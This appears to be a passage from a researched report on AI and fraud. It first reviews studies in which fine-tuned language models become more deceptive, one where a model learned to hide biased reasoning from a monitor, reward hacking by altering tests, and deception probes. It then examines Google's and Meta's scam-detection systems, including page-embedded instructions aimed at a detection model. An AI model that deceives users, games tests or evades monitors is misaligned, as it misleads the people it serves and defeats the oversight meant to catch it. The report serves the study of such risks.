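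In Nadaf's tests, retraining Qwen2.5-14B on financial advice made it more inclined to give bad answers to medical questions. Training on bad medical advice had a similar effect on financial questions, but it was only about a fifth as strong. When Nadaf combined financial advice with insecure code, 41.0% of the model's answers to general questions were bad, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on the same total amount of text from a single subject.

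Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on a different set of 6,000 incorrect financial answers. The models then gave bad answers to Betley's eight questions 18% of the time on average. After training on insecure code instead, the same models gave no bad answers. So the original result does not hold for every model, and training on incorrect financial advice may produce the effect more reliably.

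Researchers have also trained models on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, a coding assistant might alter a test so that faulty code passes. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to cheat, either on harmless tasks or during the kind of training that companies use for real products, went on to misbehave more broadly. They left the public set of cheating examples out of their main comparison because it has only about 1,000 examples and they required at least 4,000. Their benchmark therefore doesn't include a rate of deception for models trained to cheat.

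### How often retrained models deceive

EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, has 3,202 questions and measures eight kinds of misconduct separately, because a single rate of "bad answers" could consist entirely of insults. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight models on 13 sets of bad examples. They excluded questions on the subject of the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice is bound to give more of it. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same requests with good answers. For the remaining set, insecure code, they trained the control on secure code, mostly written for other requests.

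Their main score is the change in the rate of misconduct as a share of the room left for it to grow:

normalised change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change, 1 means every scored answer is now bad, and a negative score means an improvement. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Behaviour | Rate before retraining | Rise in percentage points | Normalised change, bad examples | Normalised change, controls |
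|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 54% | 21 | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Invented facts | 29% | 19 | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 9% | 21 | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to human oversight | Under 1% | 23 | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 1% | 21 | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 6% | 16 | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 23% | 11 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 6% | 5 | 0.042 | −0.021 |

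Deception increased far more than anything else on the normalised score, but in percentage points it rose about as much as discrimination or abuse. The two measures differ because the models already deceived in more than half of their scored answers, so the normalising formula divides the rise by a small number. Deception still shows the widest gap between models trained on bad examples and the controls, because training on good answers made the controls somewhat more honest.

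The high starting rate has a lot to do with the questions, which EMERGE takes from MASK, an honesty test whose prompts pressure a model to deny something it knows or has just been told. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a MASK prompt as an example of a case where a model may simply be playing the part it was given. A model that writes a dishonest press statement when told to act as a press officer may have no intention of misleading the user. The results are good evidence that training on bad examples makes models more likely to state falsehoods under pressure, but weaker evidence that the models start cheating people unprompted.

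The scoring of deception is also not very reliable. EMERGE uses two other language models as judges. Their agreement with a human annotator on deception was 0.44 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average across all eight behaviours was about 0.6.

Models varied a great deal. Gemma 4 31B, a recent model from Google, barely changed on seven of the behaviours, but its rate of deception rose from 70% to about 83%. Qwen3.8-27B, also recent, hardly changed at all. Domingues and colleagues think this may be because their training method reached fewer parts of that model's unusual design, so the result may not be evidence that newer models are safer. Betley's eight questions, the common short test, can miss deception completely. After training on wrong answers to maths problems, the models gave no bad answers to these questions, yet their normalised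 change on deception was 0.31.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of deception in one test. An answer counts as deceptive if the model's written reasoning agrees with what the model otherwise treats as true but the final answer contradicts it. Before retraining, Llama 3.1 8B deceived in 26.9% of cases. The table shows the rates after fine-tuning on correct or badly wrong answers about three subjects.

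| Subject of the training data | After correct answers | After badly wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 34.5% |

The medical result is the clearest. The category scores work out to 61 deceptive answers out of 177 after training on bad medical advice and 39 out of 176 after training on good advice, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Training on insecure code left the model about as deceptive as before. Training on code with subtler security flaws raised the rate to 31.6%, so more obviously bad examples don't always have a greater effect.

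One case in Hu and colleagues' paper is very close to fraud. A retrained model told customers that a product was healthy and had no problems, although it otherwise treated the product as under investigation for harmful substances. A salesperson who knowingly did that would be making a false representation to get a sale, which section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* forbids.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) records the objection that purely narrow training data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. Hu and colleagues used such a mix, adding bad medical answers to a general training set. With only 1% bad answers, honesty scores on one part of MASK fell from their levels before training by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that 1% to 5%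 bad samples is enough to cause substantial dishonesty.

The same mixtures gave less consistent results on the stricter test. Llama deceived in 25.7% of cases after training on the general set alone, 21.1% with 5% bad answers added, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose fairly steadily, from 18.9% with no bad answers to 26.3% with 20%. A small amount of bad data can do harm in some models, but the figures don't support a general threshold.

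### A shared persona

Training a model on narrow examples about code or money can also change how it behaves on other subjects. One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of writer, because it learned in pre-training to predict text by all of them. Bad advice is evidence that the writer is reckless or malicious, so training on it may strengthen the model's representation of such a writer, or persona, which the model also uses for other subjects.

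Nadaf looked for this persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any retraining:

1. The model wrote an answer to a question under a neutral instruction.
2. It then read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful.
3. Nadaf subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. The words were identical, so the difference reflected who the model had been told was writing.
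4. For each of four subjects, Nadaf found the four directions that best captured these differences, out of the 5,120 dimensions of the model's internal state.

The persona directions for different subjects overlapped by an average of 51%, whereas random directions would overlap by less than 0.1%. The 51% overlap is not decisive evidence by itself, because the directions for writing style overlapped even more, at 80%. Features that work the same way in every subject are apparently common in this model. However, the persona directions were mostly separate from the style directions, overlapping by only 18%.

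Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, subtracting the part of its activations that lay along the shared persona directions throughout training. Without this step, 27.7% of the model's answers to general questions were bad, compared with none when it was applied. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

Conversely, adding the persona to the original model, which had never trained on bad advice, made it give bad answers. As Nadaf increased the persona's strength, the share of bad answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction at the same strength produced no misconduct.

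These results are strong evidence that the persona directions can cause broad misconduct. The second result is less surprising than it looks, though, because Nadaf found the directions by telling the model that the writer was dangerously reckless, and one would expect adding them to make it act recklessly. It doesn't follow that ordinary retraining works in the same way.

The removal result has a different problem. The model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to zero. Perhaps the removal prevented the model from learning the bad examples, in which case there was nothing to spread to other subjects. Nadaf points out that this score comes from the same scale as the main result, so the drop is not independent evidence either way. The experiment would be more convincing if the model had learned to give risky financial advice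 but stayed honest about everything else.

Removing the directions was less effective after retraining. When Nadaf tried it then, only 36% of the misconduct disappeared. Attempts to edit the persona out of the retrained model's weights failed. A company that discovers misconduct after fine-tuning would therefore probably do better to retrain from a clean copy, at least until someone finds a way to repair the retrained model.

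### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misconduct spreads to whatever the model already represents as similar to the training data. They think personas are the wrong explanation, and that the effect looks mysterious only because people are poor judges of what a model treats as similar.

They tested this with six base models and four sets of bad examples, including risky financial advice, in 12 combinations. First they averaged the base model's internal activations for the training requests to find a central point. Then they measured how far each of 822 real user requests lay from that point:

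distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The team chose requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another model then scored how "evil" each of the fine-tuned model's answers was, from 0 to 100.

Answers to nearby requests were more evil. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that every increase in distance brought a decrease in evilness. In the base models, it was only −0.07. Distance therefore predicts fairly well, before any retraining, which requests will bring out the misconduct.

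The figure of −0.73 may slightly overstate the support for the theory. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 requests, which smooths out a lot of variation, and they reported the result from each model's best-performing layer. Another possible cause is how open-ended the requests were. In the three sets of bad advice, open-ended requests tended to lie closer to the training data, and they give a model more scope to misbehave. The insecure-code set didn't show this pattern, so open-endedness can't explain the whole result.

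Their experiments with format are harder to explain away. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as conversational advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced an average of 52.5% less misconduct than the advice versions. Training on harmless but unusual opinions, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos", also caused broad misconduct, though nobody would infer from those opinions that the speaker was a criminal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn from the implied intent of their examples.

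The team found no single direction for misconduct either. In Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the directions extracted after medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the financial and insecure-code directions had a similarity of only 0.18. When the team removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model behaved worse.

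Nadaf's evidence for a common direction came from models trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, all in the same conversational format. These models' directions had a similarity score of 0.90, as expected under either explanation. The code results are a better test, and so far they support Li, Dai and colleagues' explanation. But Nadaf also searched the untrained model and found that the directions for code were largely shared with those for other subjects.

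The two explanations may be compatible. Li, Dai and colleagues show that prompting a model to act as an evil character makes it worse regardless of distance, so retraining doesn't switch the whole model to such a character. But retraining could strengthen a persona mainly on requests that resemble the training data. Nadaf's retrained model gave bad answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions and none in the other 25, which would fit this explanation. Researchers could test it by removing the persona during training on several formats and checking whether distance still predicts the remaining misconduct.

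*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* summarises a third idea, from work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that models learn a broad change of character more easily than a narrow one. The bad examples never show the model behaving well on another subject, so training on them does not penalise the broader change. This would help to explain why a persona is easy to add and hard to confine, but it does not explain which requests will be affected most.

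### Whether one probe can detect every kind of deception

If models had one general representation of deception, a detector trained on simple lies might also find frauds that nobody had thought of. Researchers look for such a representation with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A typical probe gives each of the numbers in the internal state h a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

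probability of deception = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training a probe sets its weights w and constant b but doesn't change the language model. These probes are meant to detect deception by the model, so they would not flag a scam text that a customer receives.

*Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on true and false answers about geography, given by a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The probe separated true from false answers about science and history perfectly, and training on either of those subjects worked just as well. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise this template rather than the difference between true and false answers.

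*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that this kind of shortcut is a serious problem. Probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed when the researchers made trivial changes of style. Adding as few as four styles to the training data made the probes work on unfamiliar styles too. Varied examples had also helped in Gibson and colleagues' small networks. The probes detected whether the model was operating under deceptive instructions, and they responded even when its answer happened to be correct.

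Deceptions differ in much more than style. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared general probes with probes suited to particular types of deception. The best single probe improved AUROC, the ranking measure also used in the PolicyMem tests, by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type could have improved it by 0.108. They made that choice after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, although tests on artificial data suggested that a developer who knew the type in advance could reach it.

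Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which deceptions worry them and use matching probes. This is sensible for known threats but doesn't help with a new type of deception, because nobody knows which probe to choose. They also found that 70.6% of the variation in performance depended on the pair of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, used to create the training examples. A probe's apparent performance may therefore depend more on the wording of those instructions than on the subject of the lies.

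Another way to test for a general representation of deception is to compare lies that a model tells on instruction with those it tells spontaneously, for example to hide insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on each kind and tested them on the other. The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its activations, and found that a direction in those activations that shows when a model is deceiving may do little to stop it.

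Current evidence suggests that models have several partly overlapping representations of deception. Some probes transfer to new cases, but researchers have not shown that any would detect an entirely new kind of deceit.

### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

To test a deception probe, researchers need model answers that are correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. These labels are much harder to obtain than the labels on messages used to test a fraud detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so applying the label requires knowing what a model believes and what it is trying to do. Courts have trouble establishing intent even with witnesses, and a language model's beliefs may not be definite enough to establish at all.

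Deception can be instinctive or deliberate. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, without considering what they will think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model can produce either kind of deception, and the two may look identical in a transcript.

Other researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been hiding its reasons on purpose, or it might only have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. A probe for deceit should flag the summaries only in the first case.

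A model's beliefs can also shift with the prompt. If a prompt leads a model to accept that a product is safe, its statement that the product is safe is honest, even if it gave the opposite answer in another conversation. A researcher who compared the two answers would probably mark the claim of safety as a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties and expect none to be enough on its own. The simplest is to detect statements that a model treats as false, without judging intent. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that several probes presented as deception detectors already do something like this, because their training labels effectively mark lies. One of the older probes was trained only on plain facts about cities and translations from Spanish. But even an accurate lie detector would miss a fraud that depends on omission, such as the Tribune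 Company's silence about its inflated circulation.

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues think is reasonable with current models but may not be in future. Another method is to retrain a model to deceive, so that researchers know when it should be deceiving. But a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. The same doubt applies to the models in EMERGE.

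### Recognising fraud and committing it

This does not mean that a model that recognises many kinds of fraud is likely to commit them. Both fraudsters and police officers need to know how fraud works. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a retrained model's reasoning included a correct warning that an advertising plan was unethical, but its final answer recommended the plan. Better recognition would not have helped, because the model had already recognised the deception.

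Fine-tuning a fraud detector also differs from the training that leads to emergent misalignment, which teaches a model to give bad answers itself. A bank puts the scam text in the input and trains the model to answer truthfully, with "fraud" or "honest". This has more in common with the training of EMERGE's controls, which became slightly less deceptive. None of these studies retrained a fraud detector, but it would be fairly easy to check whether fine-tuning makes a detector more deceptive by giving it EMERGE's deception questions before and after.

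A company has more reason to be careful when it trains a model to *write* scam messages, perhaps to produce test data for its detector. Those training examples would show the model deceiving people, as the insecure code did. The security-course control suggests stating the purpose of the messages in every training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* suggests testing the finished model with prompts that use similar wording, because misconduct could return when a user mentions fraud training.

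Efforts to prevent bad conduct might also make a model worse at recognizing fraud. In one of Nadaf's experiments, fine-tuning was blocked from changing a set of weight directions linked to the persona. The model became somewhat less likely to misbehave, but its score for portraying a capable bad character fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Imagining what a fraudster would write next probably helps in spotting a new scam, and Nadaf did not test whether the model could still do that.

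## Evidence from systems in use

In an experiment, researchers can leave out a category of fraud and count how much of it a model misses. A company that screens live advertisements or messages doesn't have a list of the frauds it missed. It mostly publishes totals of what it removed, which are much harder to interpret.

### Google's claim about new financial scams

Lennox (2024), who managed ads safety at Google, wrote in *Our 2023 Ads Safety Report* that the company's older machine-learning models often needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of examples of forbidden content. He claimed that language models need less help with new schemes. His main example was Google's policy on unreliable financial claims, which covers get-rich-quick schemes. Fraudsters adapt these schemes to whatever is fashionable, such as digital currencies, while honest firms advertise similar products. According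 to Lennox, language models are better at recognising a new financial trend, spotting the people who abuse it and telling a legitimate business from a scam.

This would be a new scheme within a known category, because it changes the product but keeps the promise of easy money. Lennox gave no recall or false positive rate to support the claim. He wrote that Google had "only just begun" to use language models for this work.

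The same report describes a wave of fraud that Google's automated systems did not handle alone. From late 2023, fraudsters ran ads that showed public figures, often in deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI). Google set up a dedicated team, which looked for patterns in the fraudsters' behaviour and trained the automated models to detect similar ads. Google also revised its misrepresentation policy so that it could suspend the advertisers faster.

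Impersonation is a very old kind of fraud, so a system that extended its rules well should have needed less help with it. Automatic extension was apparently too slow or too unreliable against a large, organised campaign. This doesn't show that language models failed, because the older models may still have been doing most of the fraud detection.

The policy change points to another limit, because even if a model recognises an ad as deceptive, the company needs a rule that allows it to act. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reports that the revised policy, from March 2024, bans ads that get money or information by impersonating a public figure, brand or organisation, or by falsely implying their endorsement. This wording describes a method of deception without specifying the story, so it covers ads that impersonate a bank as well as those that impersonate a film star.

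### Three years of totals

*Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) reported more than 50 improvements to Google's language models. The models helped to find signs of fraud, such as illegitimate payment details, while an advertiser was still setting up an account. More than 100 experts worked on impersonation ads. Google suspended over 700,000 accounts, and reports of this kind of scam fell by 90%. These results came from the combined effect of the experts' work, retrained models and a new policy.

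The table combines Google's figures with 2024 totals from Neowin's *Google stopped 5.1 billion rogue ads from reaching users* and the trade publication PPC Land.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Of these, tied to scams | No total | 415 million | 602 million |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 12.7 million | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
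| Of these, tied to scams | No total | Over 5 million | 4 million |

Google says in *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* that tools based on Gemini, its main language model, dramatically improved its ability to stop harmful ads in 2025. It states that its systems caught over 99% of the ads that broke its rules before anyone saw them, and that it reduced wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80%.

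Only about 7% of the 8.3 billion ads were tied to scams, while PPC Land lists 1.29 billion for abusing the ad network and 755 million for breaking rules on personalised ads. The number of scam ads rose by 45% in a year, but better detection, more fraud or more copies of the same ads could each have caused the increase.

The 99% figure is the share of violating ads that Google stopped before anyone saw them, out of those its systems or staff eventually recognised. It differs from recall because it leaves out violating ads that Google never noticed. Suppose fraudsters submit 2,000 scam ads. Google stops 990 before anyone sees them, removes another 10 after complaints, and never notices the remaining 1,000, which run. The published figure would be 99%, but recall before serving would be 49.5%. The figure would still be 99% if all the unnoticed ads belonged to a new category.

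The 80% drop in wrongful suspensions is good for honest advertisers, but part of it may be due to Google suspending fewer accounts. Google suspended 36% fewer accounts in 2025 than in 2024, so wrongful suspensions would have fallen by about 36% even with the same error rate. If the 80% refers to the number of mistakes, the share of suspensions that were mistaken fell by about 69%, which is still a big improvement. But Google doesn't give the number of mistakes in either year, and it presumably learns of many of them only when an advertiser appeals.

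### ALF, a model of advertisers

Google has published detection rates for one system that looks for fraudulent advertisers, though the system is not a general language model. *ALF* (Rajagopalan, Vronsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that judges an advertiser's whole account. In the paper's example, an advertiser has a new account, runs ads for a famous brand and has had one card payment declined. Any of these could be innocent, but together they strongly suggest fraud.

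ALF stands for Advertiser Large Foundation model, and Google built it in stages:

1. Separate models convert an advertiser's text, images and videos into lists of numbers. ALF combines these with account data, such as the account's age and billing details.
2. In pre-training, ALF processes over 100 million daily snapshots of advertisers. It learns to reconstruct snapshots that the researchers have altered and to match each altered version with its original.
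3. Fine-tuning on labelled cases teaches it to give a probability that an advertiser is breaking a policy.

ALF has about 322 million trainable weights, far fewer than even the small Llama models in the scam tests. Nobody can give it a written rule or a description of a new scheme. Its background knowledge is mainly about how advertisers behave, although the model that converts the text adds some knowledge of language.

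The researchers compared ALF with Google's previous model on three financial abuse policies, which they identify only by letter.

| Policy | Precision, previous model | Precision, ALF | Recall, previous model | Recall, ALF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.3% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| B | 80% | 88% | 35% | 37% |
| C | 99.2% | 99.5% | 21.0% | 64.0% |

The paper's abstract highlights a gain in recall of over 40 percentage points for policy C and a precision of 99.8% for policy A. Out of every 1,000 advertisers who break policy C, ALF would find 640 and the previous model 210, and each model would wrongly flag only two or three honest advertisers. For policy A, ALF would reduce wrong flags from about 42 to two for every 1,000 violators. The paper gives less attention to policy B, where ALF still misses 63% of violators.

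The previous model was a strong baseline because Google had chosen it after an extensive automated search. The test set was realistic, with over 10 million snapshots from a later period than the training data, but like other splits by date, it tests only the changes that happened to occur between the two periods. The researchers did not leave a category of fraud out of the training data or report a separate score for new schemes, and they list better detection of changing abuse as future work.

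A second test on policy C is hard to reconcile with the first. It uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over every level of recall from 0 to 1. ALF was only slightly ahead, scoring 0.46 against 0.41 for the previous model and 0.45 for a standard method based on decision trees that used no text or images. A detector with the first test's 64% recall and 99.5% precision would have to score at least 0.62, because its precision would stay close to 1 over most of the first 64% of the range. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the two tests must have used different data or labels.

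ALF's scores depended mostly on account data. For financial fraud, such as paying for ads with stolen cards, ALF scored 0.898 on the same measure with account data alone, 0.451 with the ads' content alone and 0.910 with all the data. Content mattered more for harms such as phishing websites, where adding it raised the score from 0.626 to 0.667. The tests on card payments showed a similar pattern.

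In its 2025 summary, Google credits Gemini with analysing account age, behaviour and campaign patterns, much the same kinds of data that ALF uses. The yearly totals don't separate the contributions of Gemini, ALF, identity checks and human reviewers.

### What reaches the language model

Large language models are too slow and expensive to examine every ad, so companies use cheaper systems to choose which ads the models examine. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for 400 million image ads from a 30-day period. The system first selected ads that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a bad record or received high scores from older models. It then removed duplicates and took a varied sample, which left about 400,000 ads, or one in a thousand. A language model labelled those, and the system copied each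 label to nearly identical ads.

This arrangement found roughly twice as many violations as an older model, with higher precision. The policy concerned sexual content, so the result is not evidence about fraud. A fraud system built the same way could miss a new scam from a new account, because the scam might not resemble any known violation and so would never reach the language model, even if the model could have judged it well.

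OpenAI likewise puts small classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model, in areas such as biology and self-harm. It sets them for high recall, so they miss little harmful content but also pass on a lot of harmless content. Safety Reasoner sometimes reviews content in the background so that users don't have to wait. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

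The overall recall of two stages is the product of their separate recalls:

overall recall = share of fraud the first stage passes on × share of that fraud the second stage flags

Suppose a small classifier passes 98% of familiar scams to a language model but only 40% of a new kind, and the language model flags 90% of the fraud it receives. The system then catches 88% of the familiar scams and 36% of the new ones. The language model generalises well, but it never receives 60% of the new scams. Ma and colleagues' scam-call system also missed cases because its small model did not pass them on.

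In Google's Chrome browser, the first stage is closer to a fixed rule. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe a defence against websites that pretend a visitor's computer has a virus and then sell a useless repair. It works in three steps:

1. Chrome looks for behaviour typical of these scams, such as a page's use of a function that captures certain keys.
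2. If it finds any, Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's own computer, analyses the page and extracts signals such as its apparent purpose.
3. Chrome sends these signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites, which combines them with other information and decides whether to show a warning.

Google runs the model on the user's computer because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes and may disappear before a central system examines it. Some sites also show security systems a harmless version. Engadget's *Chrome will now use Gemini Nano to catch scams* repeats Google's claim that the feature can stop scams the company has not seen before. At launch, this mostly meant new websites running a known scheme. Bawa and colleagues planned to cover parcel and unpaid-toll scams later, which suggests Google extends the system one type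 of scam at a time. They were also studying how fraudsters might evade it, for example by hiding instructions to the model in a page.

Companies can also use a language model to correct the cheaper systems' false alarms. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) selected advertisers that older classifiers had probably flagged too often. They gave an early Gemini model a profile of each advertiser and let it use any information about the brand from its training. It classified 95% of advertisers correctly in a small hand-labelled sample. A summary of the paper on Google's research site reports 65% fewer wrongly flagged advertisers at about the same recall. This work also concerned sexual content. In fraud detection, brand knowledge could cause errors as well as prevent them, because a model may have no information about a small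 honest shop and a great deal about the company that a fraudster is impersonating.

### Warnings during calls and chats

Google warns Android users while a possible scam is happening. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who wants payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. The phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. Gemini Nano analyses calls on newer Pixel phones, and smaller models do so on older ones.

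Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes the expansion of the text message warnings to more than 20 countries. On the latest phones in three of those countries, a Gemini model looks for the conversational patterns of fake job offers and romance scams. Prompted models did badly on romance scams in Lu and Butler's tests, and following the whole conversation should help a model detect them.

According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the call feature is off until the user turns it on, and no audio or transcript leaves the phone. This protects privacy but makes recall hard to measure. Google can't listen to the calls that produced no warning, so it would need volunteers or staged calls to find out how many scams the feature misses.

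Another Android warning works without analyzing the conversation. Google (2025) announced a pilot with the British banking companies Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. If a customer opens the banking app while sharing their screen and on a call with an unknown contact, the phone warns them and lets them end the call with one tap. Although the rule is fixed, it should cover many stories the fraudster might tell, including ones nobody has thought of yet, because it targets a step that different scams share. It won't help if the fraudster doesn't need to see the screen.

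The banks in this pilot are partners in Google's warning system, and the warning is not evidence of how well their own payment models work. Lin and colleagues' experiment with a Chinese payment company comes closer to providing such evidence, but it tested models on past orders.

Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) describes a comparable feature in Messenger. When a chat with a new contact contains patterns of common scams, such as a suspicious job offer, the app warns the user and offers an AI review of the recent messages. Here too, an unfamiliar scam reaches the more capable model only if it contains a familiar pattern or the user is already worried.

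### Meta's figures and its internal documents

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that one new system, built to stop people from being tricked out of their login details, found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. This figure is more useful than a total because it shows what the system added to existing review. In another early test, a system detected a fake sporting-goods shop from the combination of a real logo, unusually low prices and an odd web address. Meta plans to rely mainly on such systems only where they consistently do better than its current methods.

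Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the 5,000 attempts included new schemes or only familiar ones that reviewers had no time to find. Meta also says that user reports of high-profile impersonation fell by 80%, which may be because there were fewer scams or because the scams were more convincing.

Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Internal documents that Reuters obtained are less flattering to Meta. The Reuters articles appear in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One document, from December 2024, estimated that Meta's users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. This estimate includes every appearance of an ad, so it can't be compared directly with the number of ads removed. Another document put the yearly revenue from such ads at about $7 billion.

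Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He said that a related estimate, which put scams and other banned ads at about 10% of revenue in 2024, was rough and included many legitimate ads. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents are still valuable because Meta's staff wrote them for internal use, and they describe what happened after a system flagged an advertiser.

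There is no equivalent leak to compare with Google's figures. Help Net Security's *Google wipes out 602 million scam ads with Gemini on duty* notes that fraudsters still use Google ads to pose as known brands and send people to phishing sites. According to Reuters, Meta reviewed online forums where fraudsters talk and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google.

### A threshold of 95%

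According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Advertisers who scored lower but still looked suspicious had to pay more to win an ad auction, a measure the company called a "penalty bid". Much of the fraud came from advertisers Meta's systems had flagged, so the problem was often not a failure to recognize fraud.

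A high threshold is particularly bad for catching new kinds of fraud. In an invented example, a model scores 100,000 advertisers. The model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the advertisers it scores at 80% are fraudsters.

| Group | Advertisers | Model's score | Fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scam | 1,000 | 97% | 970 |
| New scam | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 0.1% | 98 |

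The model has generalised very well. It never trained on the new scam, yet it rates advertisers running it as 800 times as likely to be fraudsters as ordinary ones. But with a threshold of 95%, the company bans only the first group, so its overall recall is 52% and its recall on the new scam is zero. Lowering the threshold to 75% would raise recall to 95% without any change to the model, but the company would ban 230 honest advertisers instead of 30.

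The model could recognise the new scam, but this wasn't apparent from the bans alone. Similarly, Qwen2-7B ranked bank transfers fairly well but hardly ever flagged them.

Good calibration can make unfamiliar fraud harder to catch. Rajagopalan and colleagues gave ALF a final layer meant to produce reliable estimates of uncertainty, including for cases unlike its training data. A well-calibrated model should often give unfamiliar fraud a lower score than familiar fraud, so a company that acts only on near-certainty will miss much of the unfamiliar fraud.

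There are fair reasons to set a high threshold, because a wrongful ban can ruin a small business. Suppose a company compares the harm of a wrongful ban, C, with the harm that a fraudster does if left alone, L. It should ban an advertiser when the probability of fraud, p, satisfies:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L)

A 95% threshold makes sense on this basis only if C is 19 times L. A platform that counts victims' losses will get a larger L, and therefore a lower threshold, than one that considers mainly its own revenue. Reuters reports that in early 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, including revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

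Companies can also act on scores that fall between "probably honest" and "almost certainly fraudulent". Rajagopalan and colleagues mention asking an advertiser for identification instead of suspending the account. Google also limits how often it shows ads from some unfamiliar advertisers, for instance when their connection to a brand they mention is unclear. Meta's penalty bids are a similar response. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. But a fraudster who pays the higher price still reaches victims, whereas an identity check might stop him. Meta now plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%.

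Besides the threshold, the documents describe small advertisers whom Meta blocked only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and big spenders who could collect more than 500 without being blocked. After an automatic flag, ads from some Chinese agencies stayed up until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen.

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested these arrangements with ads promising a return of 10% a week, or over 14,000% a year compounded. He bought the ads through accounts linked to such agencies, and they reached more than 20,000 people in a week. The ads promoted an obvious get-rich-quick scheme, and the test is strong evidence that Meta's enforcement failed. It is weaker evidence that the model failed, because the model may have flagged the ads without any effect.

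### The spirit and the letter

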